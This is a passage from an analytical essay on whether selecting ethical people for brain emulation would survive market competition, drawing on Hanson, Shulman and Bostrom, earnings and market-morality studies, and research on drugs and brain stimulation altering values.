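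### When an emulation can't pay its running cost

In the takeover example, an ethical lineage can keep growing and still lose its majority. Suppose the wage is $25,000 a year and the running cost is $10,000, as at one stage of the earlier lawyer example. An emulation that refuses 5% of its work still earns $23,750 and has money left for copies. If the wage falls to $10,000, the same emulation earns $9,500 and needs $500 a year from savings or a subsidy to keep running.

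The sum is small for one emulation, since savings of $10,000 invested at 5% a year would cover the shortfall indefinitely. But every copy needs its own $10,000, so a lineage of a million would need $10 billion, which it could no longer save out of wages. Without that money, the outcome depends on how the copies share their earnings. A lineage of 1,000 that pooled its wages could afford to run 950 copies the next year, and would halve in about fourteen years. If each copy had a separate loan and no savings, all 1,000 would default in the first year.

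An ethical lineage can also fail without its own earnings falling. Shulman argues that when wages barely cover subsistence, a modest productivity advantage would let a new lineage outbid others for hardware, until emulations that depend on wages couldn't afford to exist. In the lawyer example, a lineage that produced 5% more could push the running cost to $10,500. An emulation that had broken even at $10,000 would then be $500 short, even if it refused no work. One that owned its hardware could ignore the higher rent, but it would give up the chance to lease that hardware to someone more profitable.

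How soon this happens depends on how close wages come to the running cost. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, once there are scans of 1,000 people competing for jobs and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. An emulation paid four times its running cost could refuse three quarters of its work and still break even. On these figures, small scruples might not bankrupt an emulation for a long time, but they would still slow its lineage's growth if rivals spent the extra money on copies.

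### Two ways to be outcompeted

Bostrom distinguishes two senses in which one kind of agent can outcompete another. In one, the losers gradually lose their resources to the winners and die out. In the other, the losers survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but their share of the population and its wealth steadily shrinks. He is concerned with eudaemonic agents, his term for beings that keep consciousness and activities worth having for their own sake. An agent can be eudaemonic without being ethical, and vice versa, but the distinction between dying out and shrinking in share applies to any trait that slows copying.

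Suppose the number of ethical emulations grows by 3% a round and the others grow 5% faster. After 104 rounds, there are nearly 22 times as many ethical emulations, but their share has fallen from nearly all of the population to half. If the total population were fixed, the same change in share would halve their numbers, and they would be heading for extinction.

Bostrom thinks even the shrinking share would be a disaster, because the winners would use up resources that eudaemonic agents could have put to better purposes. Strict property rights might protect what the losers already own, though he doubts they could hold on to it forever. How much a shrinking share matters for ethical selection depends on the purpose of the selection. It is tolerable if the aim was to give some decent people long and happy lives as emulations, but their share of wealth and power becomes crucial if the aim was,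 as Shulman hopes, to have decent people in charge when somebody sets up a singleton.

### How the original choice gets overridden

The simplest way to override ethical selection is to scan new people without an ethical test, as a company could do if it wanted more obedient workers. The Price equation as written leaves these newcomers out, because it traces every emulation at the end of a round to one at the start. If new scans that would take any job made up 1% of the population each round, ethical emulations would lose their majority after about 68 rounds, even if the original selection were flawless and nobody had any advantage in copying.

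Some founders in the chosen group can be copied more than others without any new scans. Even founders who passed the same test will differ in how much work they refuse, how much they give away and how little they will live on. Lenders can favour those whose scruples cost least without choosing anyone the programme would have rejected.

Finally, emulations' values can change after the scan, through ordinary experience or because an owner deliberately alters them. Shulman warns that if some alterations raise productivity but risk insanity or a change of values, competition could force lineages to adopt them anyway. Small changes matter most at the beginning. In the takeover example, if one ethical emulation in a thousand lost its scruples each round, the transmission term would start out about three times as large as the selection term.

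A project that controlled the only scanner could stop outsiders from entering, but it would also have to control copying to maintain the proportions of its own founders in the population. Neither kind of control would stop an ethical founder from becoming less ethical.

### Why keeping bad minds out isn't enough

Bostrom argues that we can't rely only on preventing harmful variants from arising. He grants that uploads could avoid copying errors almost completely by checking each copy against its original before running it. But an exact copy still changes as it meets new ideas and acquires new abilities, and it may be impossible to predict what character will result. Preventing every dangerous change might require a static society that banned experiments and improvements. Bostrom thinks such a society would be undesirable in itself.

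Even a few exceptions can undermine the selection of ethical uploads. Suppose a programme chose perfectly ethical founders, but one copy in a population of a million later became willing to take any job. If that copy's descendants outgrew the rest by 5% a round, they would be half the population after about 283 rounds. That is less than three times as long as it would take if one emulation in 163 were unscrupulous at the start.

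Bostrom also argues that some people already alive would surely upload, copy themselves freely and give up leisure if it helped them multiply, and that their descendants would eventually dominate. To prevent this, those people would have to disappear from the population, and he sees no practical and ethical way to make that happen. Ethical selection offers a partial answer, because the people who run the scanners can decline to scan such people. That works only while nobody else has a scanner. Hanson expects that without a world government or strong international agreements, some country would develop uploads even if others banned them.

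The argument against prevention is strong if scanning spreads, but weaker during the early period, when one project might control it. Even then, the project would have to deal with value drift. Bostrom thinks prevention could still play a supporting role where the harm is clear and the measures are cheap and ethical.

He also does not predict that valuable minds will disappear. He says that we have no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that evolution will favour their competitors by default. He is arguing against the confidence that evolution will keep producing good things because it has done so before. *Superintelligence 18*, a summary of part of his later book, also says that good traits that evolved in the past may not survive selection in new circumstances.

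### What would weaken the selection

With a lot of slack, small scruples wouldn't bankrupt anyone. The unscrupulous share could still grow, because a lineage that earns $40,000 can use its surplus to outgrow one that earns $38,000. Slack protects the original balance only if lineages spend the extra money on something other than copies. If they spend it on copies, the new workers push wages down and the slack disappears, unless demand for their work grows as fast as their numbers.

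Licensing could break the link between a lineage's profit and how many copies it has. If a law allowed each founder 1,000 copies, and every founder used the full allowance, fitness would be the same for all and the selection term would be zero. The less scrupulous lineages might still get richer, and so gain the kind of influence that Bostrom worries about. If the government auctioned the licences, selection would return, because the lineages with the highest earnings could buy the most.

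Licensing would also be hard to enforce. Shulman expects unprecedented incentives for piracy, because emulated labour would make up much more of a business's costs than any software does now. Hanson accepts that strong global limits on copying could prevent the low-wage economy he describes, but thinks they would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. Emulations might instead agree to limit their own numbers, though *The Age of Em*, in a passage that Econlib quotes, assumes they don't.

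If unscrupulous emulations had no advantage, the market would not systematically shift the balance between ethical and unscrupulous lineages. Luck still could, as when a lineage booms because its founder knew the right trade. Gardner explains that researchers often define fitness as an expected value to keep such accidents out of the selection term. If ethical emulations earned more than the others, their share would grow. With a 5% advantage for the ethical lineages, the share descended from the 0.6% of founders who would take any job would halve about every fourteen rounds.

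## Whether ethical traits cost or earn money

In the takeover example, ethical emulations earn 5% less than their rivals by assumption. Whether they would actually earn less depends on which ethical traits they have. Most employers would rather have an honest bookkeeper than a dishonest one, so honesty may earn at least as much money as it loses. A lawyer who gives away a tenth of her income has less to spend on copies of herself, however good her work is. Both have good character, so the premise that ethics lowers profit has to be tested one trait at a time.

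A useful test is to ask who would pay for an emulation with the trait, and who would pay for one without it.

| Trait | Who would pay for it | Who would pay to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty towards employers | Anyone who can't easily check the work | Only the employer's rivals |
| Cooperation | Employers who need teams | Employers whose workers might cooperate to raise wages |
| Refusing harmful orders | The likely victims | Employers who profit from the harm |
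| Care for outsiders | Patients, pupils and charities | Employers who profit at outsiders' expense |
| Giving money away | Hardly anyone | Lenders and owners who want to fund copies |
| Taking leisure | Employers, if rest improves the work | Whoever pays for the hardware |
| Refusing to make short-lived copies | Employers who need workers to remember things | Employers with many short tasks |

### Honesty and cooperation

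Employers would pay for honesty because checking work costs money. Suppose each emulated bookkeeper has a 1% chance per year of stealing $100,000. The expected loss is $1,000 a year, a tenth of the running cost in the lawyer example, so an employer could pay an honest bookkeeper almost $1,000 more a year and still come out ahead. Copying makes the risk worse because a thousand copies of one bookkeeper, facing the same temptation, might all steal in the same week.

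In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects emulations to agree to spend some of their time in simulations they can't distinguish from reality. An emulation in an unusual situation would then suspect a test and be especially loyal. This would reduce what employers pay for honesty as a trait, because an emulation that fears a test does the same work as an honest one.

Employers would also want a narrow kind of honesty. A fraudster, for example, needs a bookkeeper who won't steal from him but will lie to the tax office. Market selection could therefore preserve honesty towards employers for a very long time while eroding honesty towards everyone else.

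In his notes on *The Age of Em*, Oesterheld reports Hanson's claim that smarter people tend to be more cooperative, patient, rational and law-abiding. Employers would choose emulations for their productivity, so the emulations would tend to have these traits too. Hanson also expects most working emulations to have a subjective age of 50 or more, because productivity peaks around then. This would also favor cooperation, since older people lie less, commit fewer crimes and trust others more.

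Competition between teams might strengthen this tendency. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* describes the standard puzzle: free riders benefit from their group's cooperation without contributing, so cooperation should decay, even though cooperative groups do better than uncooperative ones. If groups compete, traits that help the whole group could spread. Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams together, which would suit this kind of selection well, because employers wouldn't want more copies of a team whose members undermined each other.

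Good teammates can still treat everyone else badly. Hanson expects members of a lineage to trust each other more than we trust our families, and thinks nepotism would be a bigger problem for emulations than it is for us. Employers would need strong policies to suppress it. They would also avoid workers who cooperated to hold out for higher wages, even if they did so out of loyalty to one another.

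### Refusing harmful orders

An engineer who won't skip a safety check saves her employer money if he owns the building that might burn down. If somebody else owns it, he may lose the contract because she refuses. The future victims of the fire would gladly pay her to refuse, but they usually don't know they will be victims, so the employer is often the only one offering her money. Of the traits in the table, refusing to skip safety checks is the clearest case of ethics that protects other people at the employer's expense.

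In another Econlib (2016) post, Caplan expects us to treat his "robot-like" emulations as slaves, and argues that this would make at least 90% of the details in Hanson's book wrong. Hanson thinks slavery is possible but that low wages would remove most of the profit from it, since free emulations would work for little more than they cost to run. This addresses the worry about unpaid labour better than the worry about obedience, because an owner might want a worker who can't refuse an order even if she costs as much as a free one.

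Hanson's predictions about free emulations also point towards obedience. He expects them to behave like people who get and keep power today, which includes flattering their bosses more and criticising them less. According to Oesterheld's notes, Hanson also thinks poorer emulations would probably return to something like the values of farming societies and accept authority and hierarchy more readily than we do.

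However, total obedience can also cost employers money. A worker who never objects will carry out mistaken orders as well as wicked ones, and most employers would pay for an engineer who warns them that a bridge will collapse. They would pay less for one who says that the bridge shouldn't be built because it would flood a village. The market could therefore reward workers for using independent judgement about how to do a job, but penalise them for using it to decide whether the job should be done.

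### Caring about outsiders and giving money away

An emulation can care about strangers, animals or biological humans at no cost to anyone, as long as caring doesn't change what it does at work. Caring might be an advantage in nursing, teaching or counselling. It becomes expensive when it leads an emulation to turn down work, get distracted or spend money.

Oesterheld collects several reasons why emulations might care more or less about others than we do, and they conflict:

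- Emulations have no need to farm animals or test drugs on them, so they would have less reason to explain away animals' interests.
- Most would have no children, which could make them more compassionate towards others.
- Hanson expects emulations to suffer little, because they could control their surroundings and even their own brains. Oesterheld suggests that this might make them care less about others' suffering.
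- The values of farming societies include less sharing, and less concern about violence towards foreigners, slaves and animals.
- People around 50 tend to support war less than younger people do.

Most of these effects come from how emulations would live and have little bearing on which emulations would be profitable. Differences in who is willing to supply minds could affect selection more directly. Oesterheld notes that scanning children might become attractive because they would adapt more easily to the new economy. This could favour ruthless countries and the children of psychopathic parents, who are themselves more likely to be psychopathic.

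An employer who gets the same work for the same wage doesn't care whether the worker gives the money away, but a lender does, because money given to charity can't repay a loan or fund a copy. Oesterheld concludes that emulations would lack the resources for altruism that modern elites have, because they would work more and earn less. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* responds similarly to the idea that employers would select workers willing to hand back their pay, saying that workers on near-subsistence wages would have little to donate.

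Some of the usual targets of charity, such as the alms, schools and hospitals listed in Oesterheld's notes, might also matter less. Hanson expects the theft of minds, whose victims could be tortured or enslaved, to inspire great moral outrage and charitable efforts instead. If so, wealthy lineages might give to protect themselves as well as others, and such giving could survive competition better than gifts to strangers who could never repay them.

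### Leisure and copies that last a day

A programme that chose founders for their benevolence would probably want the copies to have decent lives, including time off, and some of the founders would insist on it. Taking time off isn't usually a mark of good character, but it does leave time for friends, politics and good causes.

Leisure is expensive because an emulation's hardware costs money whether or not the emulation is working. If the hardware costs $10,000 a year to run, an hour of work costs $3.42 when the emulation works eight hours a day, every day, and $2.28 when it works twelve. Hanson predicts workaholic emulations that might work twelve hours per subjective day. Oesterheld likewise expects strong selection for emulations content with little leisure. Rest, like other comforts, would pay for itself only if it improved their work.

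An employer can avoid paying even for most of the rest that workers need to be productive. Hanson calls a copy a "spur" if it is made at the start of a workday and retires or ends by the close of it. The original can rest once, and many spurs can then start work refreshed without anyone paying for their evenings or sleep. Hanson estimates that spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three. That fits a working day of twelve or eight hours, which is a half or a third of the full day. He expects spurs to do most of the work, with many tasks taking about a subjective hour.

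A lineage that refused to make spurs would therefore be at a much larger disadvantage than 5%. If spurs could do the work of a $10,000 emulation for $5,000, competition would push the price of that work down towards $5,000, and a lineage that gave every worker a continuing life would need other money to cover the rest of its costs. It could still compete for jobs that depend on long experience, since a spur that ends can't pass on what it learned.

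Whether refusing to make spurs is ethical depends on whether ending a spur amounts to death. Hanson thinks emulations would instead regard it as choosing not to remember a part of themselves. Oesterheld expects them still to want at least one copy to survive, and suggests they might come to see the lineage as what matters morally, as many people care more about saving a species than about saving each animal. If they are right, a founder who is willing to make spurs may be just as kind as one who isn't. But if ending a spur is death, the cheapest way to run emulations kills people every day, and the market would select most strongly against founders who recognized this and refused.

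### How seriously to take these predictions

Oesterheld says the arguments in his list should shift probabilities "by single percentage points at most", partly because he wanted to apply them to other civilisations as well as ours, which is even harder than making predictions about Earth. He also expects more regulation than Hanson, who generally assumes competitive markets with little regulation. Any trait that regulators protected could therefore do better than Hanson's account implies.

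It is also uncertain which traits productive people have. Hanson's chapter summary includes "agreeable" among the traits he expects productive emulations to have, along with smart, conscientious and non-neurotic. Oesterheld's version of the list leaves agreeableness out. Agreeableness is the listed trait closest to kindness, and most evidence on human earnings links it to lower pay.

### What kind people earn

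Psychologists often describe personality using the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Agreeable people are considerate, trusting and cooperative. Conscientious people are organised, hard-working and reliable. Neither trait is the same as being good, since an agreeable person may go along with cruelty and a conscientious person may carry it out efficiently.

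*The Big Five personality traits and earnings* (Alderotti, Rapallini and Traverso, 2023) combined 896 estimates from 62 articles published between 2001 and 2020. More conscientious people earned more, and more agreeable people earned less. The link with conscientiousness remained in studies that accounted for education and cognitive ability. The link with agreeableness was weaker in studies that accounted for labour-market factors, and the results differed between cultures and between men and women. A second meta-analysis, *The relationship between the Big Five personality traits and earnings* (Vella, 2024), found links in the same directions for both traits.

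*Who Does Well in Life?* reports on savings as well as earnings, using a national sample of 9,646 American adults. Conscientious people earned and saved more, even after the researchers accounted for their other traits and their cognitive ability. Agreeable people earned and saved less. Savings matter here because a lineage that funds its own copies can pay for new ones only with money it has saved.

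*Do nice guys--and gals--really finish last?* (Judge, Livingston and Hurst, 2012) found over four studies that agreeable people earned less and that the gap was wider for men. Krystian's *Nice Guys Finish Last* (2011) reports that men who were below average in agreeableness earned 18% more than nicer men, or $9,772 a year. For women, the benefit of being disagreeable was minimal, according to the key findings in *Do Nice Guys -- And Gals -- Really Finish Last?* The British Psychological Society adds that agreeable people in the research had stronger social networks and less stress.

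If disagreeable emulations outgrew agreeable ones by 18% a round, the takeover example would reach its halfway point in about 31 rounds instead of 104. But there are good reasons to doubt that the pay gap would produce an equal gap in growth.

Agreeable men lose more earnings relative to disagreeable men than agreeable women do relative to disagreeable women. This suggests that agreeableness doesn't make people much worse at their jobs, since the losses should then be about equal. Judge and his colleagues point to stereotypes instead. People expect men to be disagreeable and may see those who aren't as deviant. An employer with performance records for thousands of copies of the same man would have less reason to rely on a stereotype.

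Pay is also a poor measure of which traits market selection favors. In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Econlib quotes, Hanson argues that near-subsistence wages should remove most of the extra pay that smarter, healthier or prettier workers get today, because employers could copy the best workers until they were as plentiful as any others. A valuable trait would then increase the number of copies with jobs but hardly change what each copy earned.

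Suppose an agreeable lawyer drafts as many contracts as a disagreeable one but doesn't push as hard for a raise. A lineage that pays for its own copies out of its earnings would grow more slowly if it didn't bargain hard for wages. An employer who owned copies of both lawyers, or could hire either, would prefer the agreeable one because she does the same work for less. So the same evidence about humans could predict fewer agreeable emulations or more, depending on who pays for the copying.

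The result for conscientiousness should carry over better, because reliable, careful work is valuable whoever funds the copies. Unfortunately, conscientiousness is also the weaker predictor of how an emulation would treat other people.

### What competition does to behaviour

The earnings studies compare different people, so they are evidence about the selection term of the Price equation. Other experiments test whether competition makes similar people behave worse. These are evidence about the transmission term, because they measure changes in how minds behave.

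The best-known experiment, by Falk and Szech in 2013, let people choose between money and the life of a mouse, which the experimenters would really kill. Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* reports that 46% of the 124 people who decided alone accepted the mouse's death for €10 or less. Other participants traded in pairs. A seller in charge of a mouse could agree with a buyer on how to split €20, and the mouse died if they made a deal. In this market, 72% of sellers accepted €10 or less, as did 76% in a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers.

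Some people resisted throughout. *Markets Tempt* quotes Falk and Szech's finding that 22.2% of traders in the two-person market and 24.1% in the larger one never traded. When individuals chose from a list of prices, 27.1% wouldn't let the mouse die even for €50. People in these groups would be good candidates for an ethical selection programme.

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, noticed a problem with Falk and Szech's comparison. People who decided alone did so once, while traders had ten rounds and were counted by the lowest price they accepted in any of them. Bartling and colleagues ran a new experiment in Zurich that varied the market and the number of rounds separately. Participants could take up to 20 Swiss francs for themselves or have the experimenters give 60 francs to a charity that pays for leprosy surgery in India. The table shows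 the share willing to take 10 francs or less instead of the donation, using each person's lowest price.

| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No market | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing the top left with the bottom right reproduces Falk and Szech's result almost exactly. But when the number of rounds was the same, the market made no statistically significant difference. The gap came from repetition, mostly because some people were inconsistent. In the ten-round version without a market, 57 of the 98 people who made decisions changed their price at least once. Of those 57, 51 would have taken 10 francs or less in their least generous round, but only 24 would have in their most generous round. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people may have felt a good deed licensed them to behave worse later. They don't claim that markets never erode morals.

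For emulations, the repetition is at least as worrying as the market would have been, because a worker may face the same temptation every day for years. But 30 of the 98 people never went as low as 10 francs in ten rounds, and repeated tests on copies could help find such people.

For *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) recruited 45 research teams and 18,123 participants. Each team designed its own online experiment, with one group that competed and one that didn't. Just over half of the designs measured cheating or deception, and most of the others measured donations to charity or generosity to other participants. In one experiment, people reported how many puzzles they had solved and got £0.10 for each. Those in the competitive group got another £0.70 if they reported more than a randomly chosen rival, which gave them a stronger reason to lie.

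On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse. The effect was about −0.085 in Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread among individuals. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect. If both groups' behaviour followed a bell curve, a random person from the group without competition would behave better than a random competitor about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

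The designs varied so much that the average effect can mislead. Huber and colleagues estimate that a single experiment chosen at random from designs like these could easily produce an effect anywhere from −0.48 to +0.31. The half of the designs that other teams rated highest didn't provide even suggestive evidence of harm. Competition may make people clearly worse or better depending on what they compete for. If so, its effect on emulations would also depend heavily on what they competed for.

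In these experiments, strangers played online briefly for small sums. An emulation might compete for years and lose its hardware if it failed. The results give little reason to think that competition as such quickly corrupts people, but they don't rule out much larger effects when survival is at stake. The experiments also didn't test what happens when cheaters are copied and honest people disappear.

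### How much ethics comes with productivity

Suppose good character neither costs nor earns anything directly, but productive people are slightly more ethical than average, as one would expect from Hanson's predictions. The market would still probably not continue the selection of ethical uploads, for simple statistical reasons.

This example assumes that ethics and productivity each follow a bell curve, with about two thirds of people within one standard deviation of the mean. A programme that chooses founders from the most ethical 1 in 1,000 people gets founders who average 3.4 standard deviations above the mean for ethics. Lenders later choose new founders from the most productive 1 in 1,000,000, who average 4.95 standard deviations above the mean for productivity.

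How ethical the new founders are depends on the correlation between the traits, which is 0 if the traits are unrelated and 1 if they always go together. In the standard bell-curve model for two traits, the founders' average ethics is 4.95 times the correlation.

| Correlation | New founders' average ethics, in standard deviations | Share who would also be in the top 1 in 1,000 for ethics |
|---|---|---|
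| −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.02% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 24% |
| 0.68 | 3.4 | 64% |

With a correlation of 0.1, the new founders would be a little nicer than average people, and only about one in 220 of them would have qualified for the original programme. For them to match the ethical group's average, the correlation would have to be about 0.68, even with selection a thousand times stricter. That would be an extremely strong link between two such different aspects of a person.

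Nobody has measured this correlation, because there's no agreed scale for ethics. The gap in men's pay gives a very rough idea of the size of such links. Assuming the logarithm of men's pay has a standard deviation of 0.7, an 18% gap between the less and the more agreeable halves implies a correlation of about −0.15 between agreeableness and pay. For the reasons above, the link with productivity could be weaker, or even positive. Any correlation of roughly this size is far from 0.68.

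Screening for ethics also lowers the productivity of the people selected, even if ethics and productivity are uncorrelated, because it shrinks the pool. Of about 8 billion people alive, 8 million would be in the top 1 in 1,000 for ethics. The 1,000 most productive of those would average 3.9 standard deviations above the mean for productivity, while the 1,000 most productive people in the world would average 5.3. If each standard deviation added 10% to a worker's output (another invented figure), unscreened lineages would produce about 14% more, even if the ethical founders never turned down a job.

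## Training and altering minds for profit

If an ethical lineage produces less than its rivals, its owner can try to raise the output of the copies he has instead of scanning somebody new. He can choose the best moment to copy them, train them differently, alter their software or force them to work. Any of these could change what the copies care about, even if their founder passed every test. Such changes belong to the second term of the Price equation because they happen within a lineage.

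Owners would change some values deliberately, for example to get more loyalty or fewer refusals, and others as a side effect of trying to raise output. Values can also drift through ordinary experience, whatever the owner does. An owner who deliberately makes an emulated lawyer less scrupulous knows what he has done and may hide it, while a side effect may go unnoticed because nobody is looking for it.

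### Copying a mind at its best moment

People work much better at some times than at others. Shulman lists tiredness, distraction and boredom as reasons, and adds that nobody works while asleep. An owner who regularly saved an emulation's state could find the moment when she worked best and start all her spurs (short-lived copies) from that state. For a longer job, one copy would first read the documents, and the owner would then save its state and divide the work among copies made from it. Hanson expects emulations to be able to afford a saved state at least every five subjective minutes.

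Shulman thinks this could multiply output several times over for tasks that take less than about an hour. As an invented example, suppose an emulated lawyer works twelve hours a day and averages 70% of her best pace. Each day she does 8.4 hours' work at her best pace. Copies of her made at her best moment, running one after another on the same hardware, would do nearly three times as much. Skipping her rest doubles the output, and working at her best pace multiplies it by about another 1.4.

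This method doesn't change the founder's values, but it selects among her moods. A lawyer drafting at her fastest may be too absorbed to wonder whether the contract is fair. If the owner compares her output on 1,000 days, and her output and attention to fairness both follow a bell curve with a correlation of −0.3 between them, then on her most productive day her output will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average and her attention to fairness about one below. No one has measured this correlation, and it could be positive, since tiredness can make people both less productive and more careless about fairness.

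Deleting copies after an hour could also stop a conscience from working normally. A lawyer might draft one slightly misleading contract for a client, feel uneasy about the third and resign over the tenth. If a fresh copy drafts each contract, every copy thinks it is drafting the first. Splitting a job among copies has a similar effect, because a copy that sees only one clause can't tell that the whole contract cheats a pensioner.

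The copies couldn't notice this themselves, since they all remember the founder's life up to the same moment. An outside tester could offer the same staged bribes to copies saved at her best moment and copies saved on ordinary days, and compare the results. Records of which copy did which task would help show whether the owner was hiding the purpose of a job.

### Training copies and keeping the best

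Copying a mind at its best moment raises output once, but Shulman expects improvements from training to accumulate. An owner could put thousands or millions of copies through different lessons, test them, base the next generation on the best performers and delete the rest. Hanson expects employers to want trainees whose productivity varies a lot and workers whose productivity varies little. That makes sense if they can train many copies and put only the best one to work.

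These experiments could cost far less than they earn. At the running cost in the lawyer example, training 1,000 copies for a month would cost about $830,000. If the best copy drafts 2% more contracts, and 100,000 copies of her would otherwise earn $10,000 a year each, the improvement would bring in about $20 million a year until rivals catch up. After 35 such improvements, each building on the last, she would draft twice as many contracts.

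An owner who measures only output may mistake lost scruples for good teaching. Suppose he tries 1,000 training regimes, whose effects on output follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Fifty of them also wear down the lawyer's scruples, so that she accepts work she used to refuse, which adds another 5 points. Although only one regime in twenty does this damage, the most productive regime will be a damaging one about 89% of the time. If he tried only 20 regimes, one of them damaging, the figure would be about 44%. So the more regimes he tries, the more likely he is to choose one that damages her character.

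He could avoid this by testing the trainees' honesty as well as their output. The best harmless regime would add about 10 points to output, compared with about 12 for the best of all 1,000 regimes. A careful owner would therefore give up only about two points, but that would give an advantage to a rival who skipped the honesty tests.

Owners could also train values directly. Shulman says the same experiments could produce emulations with motivations that others can trust, and an owner could use the experiments to reward obedience. An emulation might also want to change the values of her own copies. In Shulman's example, an emulation cares equally about two copies she plans to make, but wouldn't care about a copy that wasn't her descendant. Her wishes are best satisfied if the two copies care about each other, so she has a reason to train them to have this loyalty, even though she lacks it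 herself.

How far a change spreads depends partly on how many different minds it works on. When an owner tests changes on copies of one person, Shulman expects some of the lessons to apply to unrelated emulations and others only to that person's copies. The more the useful lessons are specific to one person, the further ahead a heavily studied lineage can get. If such a lineage came to dominate a trade, a training mistake could affect most of that trade's workers.

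### Altering the software

An owner could also alter the emulation itself to mimic the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most of these experiments to leave emulations impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make them more productive. The owner could save the successes and delete the failures without knowing why the successful changes worked.

Hanson expects only a limited set of useful changes, since people would still understand brains too poorly to reorganise them. He says in his earlier essay that learning to modify minds substantially could end the era of emulations. But even small changes might let a worker concentrate for longer or tolerate more boredom. The fact that brains cope fairly well with ageing and minor injuries gives little reason to expect them to cope with changes that no living brain has undergone.

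It is hard to predict how altering an emulation would affect its values, because the brain uses the same chemicals for many purposes. Dopamine, for example, affects both movement and desire. No one has altered a human emulation, but doctors have given many people drugs and electrical stimulation, and some researchers have checked for unintended changes.

### Drugs that change moral choices

*Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015) tested whether two common drugs change how much people will pay to avoid hurting someone. 89 healthy volunteers took either a placebo or citalopram, which strengthens the effects of the brain chemical serotonin. Another 86 took either a placebo or levodopa, which raises dopamine levels. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew who had taken what.

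Each volunteer then made 172 choices between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer shocks. In some choices the shocks would go to the volunteer, and in others to an anonymous stranger. The shocks were mildly painful. At the end, a computer picked one choice to carry out.

On the placebo, people demanded more money for shocking the stranger than for shocking themselves. Citalopram raised the average price of a shock to the stranger from 44p to 73p, and of a shock to oneself from 35p to 60p. People who took it chose about 35 fewer shocks for the stranger over the whole experiment. People who took levodopa chose about ten more, and did not demand significantly more money for shocking the stranger than for shocking themselves.

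Volunteers on levodopa rated their feelings on 16 scales, and their ratings didn't differ significantly from those of the placebo group. This is worrying for anyone who hopes an altered emulation would notice the change and complain, because she might sincerely report feeling normal while caring less about whom she hurt. But the levodopa result only just reached statistical significance, and the experiment didn't firmly establish that the two drugs differ in how they affect concern for the stranger relative to oneself. The effects of a single dose are also weak evidence of what years of an alteration would do.

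Evidence on longer use comes from people with Parkinson's disease. Many take dopamine agonists, drugs that act like dopamine in the brain, to help them move. Some develop impulse control disorders, such as compulsive gambling, shopping, sex or eating. *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium*, a German medical guideline, cites a survey of more than 3,000 people with Parkinson's in which 14% had such a disorder. It also cites a French study in which 46% of patients on dopamine agonists developed one within five years.

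A European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, found that every impulsive behaviour it covered was more common among people taking these drugs than among people who had never taken them. Most were also more common than among people who had stopped, which suggests that stopping the drug may help. Patients were not assigned the drugs at random, so other differences between them could explain part of these results. If the drugs are responsible, doctors trying to improve patients' movement also changed what some patients wanted.

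Alterations could also make people kinder. *Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior* (2026) reports that when researchers used a weak alternating current to synchronise activity in two distant brain regions, people became more altruistic in a game where one player decides how to divide money with another. An ethical programme could look for changes like this, but an owner who cares only about profit would have no reason to use them unless kindness brought in money.

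### Personality after brain stimulation

Deep brain stimulation is perhaps the closest medical equivalent to altering a working emulation. Surgeons implant electrodes that continuously send pulses to a small region deep in the brain, usually to relieve the movement symptoms of Parkinson's disease. The treatment improves one kind of performance but might also affect the rest of the person.

In *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (Pham, Solbakk and colleagues, 2015), 40 patients answered personality questionnaires before surgery and again after three months of stimulation. Their scores for movement problems, measured without medication, fell by about 60%. They scored lower on persistence, the tendency to keep going despite frustration. Relatives rated them as less likely to think before acting, though the patients' own ratings of this didn't change significantly.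 Scores for cooperativeness, which covers compassion and conscience, didn't change significantly either.

Only 17 patients had relatives who completed the questionnaire both times, and there was no comparison group. The patients had also roughly halved their medication. With so many comparisons, some results could be due to chance.

Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024), in *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, reported more reassuring results. Before surgery, patients named the three characteristics they most feared losing, such as kindness, humour or independence. They and a care partner, usually a spouse, rated these characteristics then and again six and twelve months after surgery. Among the 49 pairs who completed the study, both patients' and partners' ratings rose on average. By their own ratings, four patients showed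 a clear drop in at least one characteristic and 23 showed a clear rise. No patient reported a clear drop in kindness, compassion or generosity, though one care partner did.

Patients and relatives don't always agree about what has changed. *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* (Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues, 2025) reports how 17 people who had received brain stimulation thought, looking back, that they had changed. Eight thought they had become more agreeable. According to the results section, seven of their close relatives thought the patients had become less agreeable, although the abstract gives the number as four. The study was small and relied on memory, but it suggests that an altered emulation's own account of her character may not be enough.

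The disease itself may also cause some of the differences. Arten and Hamdan (2025), in *Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function*, compared 23 people on medication and stimulation, 23 on medication alone and 23 without Parkinson's. Both patient groups scored lower than the healthy group on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but hardly differed from each other on these traits. The stimulation group was less extraverted than the other two. But nobody had measured the participants before treatment, so the study can't show how they changed.

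*Subthalamic control of impulsive actions* (2024) reports that stimulation can make people decide too quickly, yet impulse control disorders become less common after the surgery. *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders* (2025) concludes that personality changes are unusual and typically mild and temporary. Altering a brain therefore does not always ruin a person's character. But doctors monitor their patients and adjust the stimulation when it causes trouble, and the profit-seeking owner of an emulated mind might do so only when the trouble reduced output.

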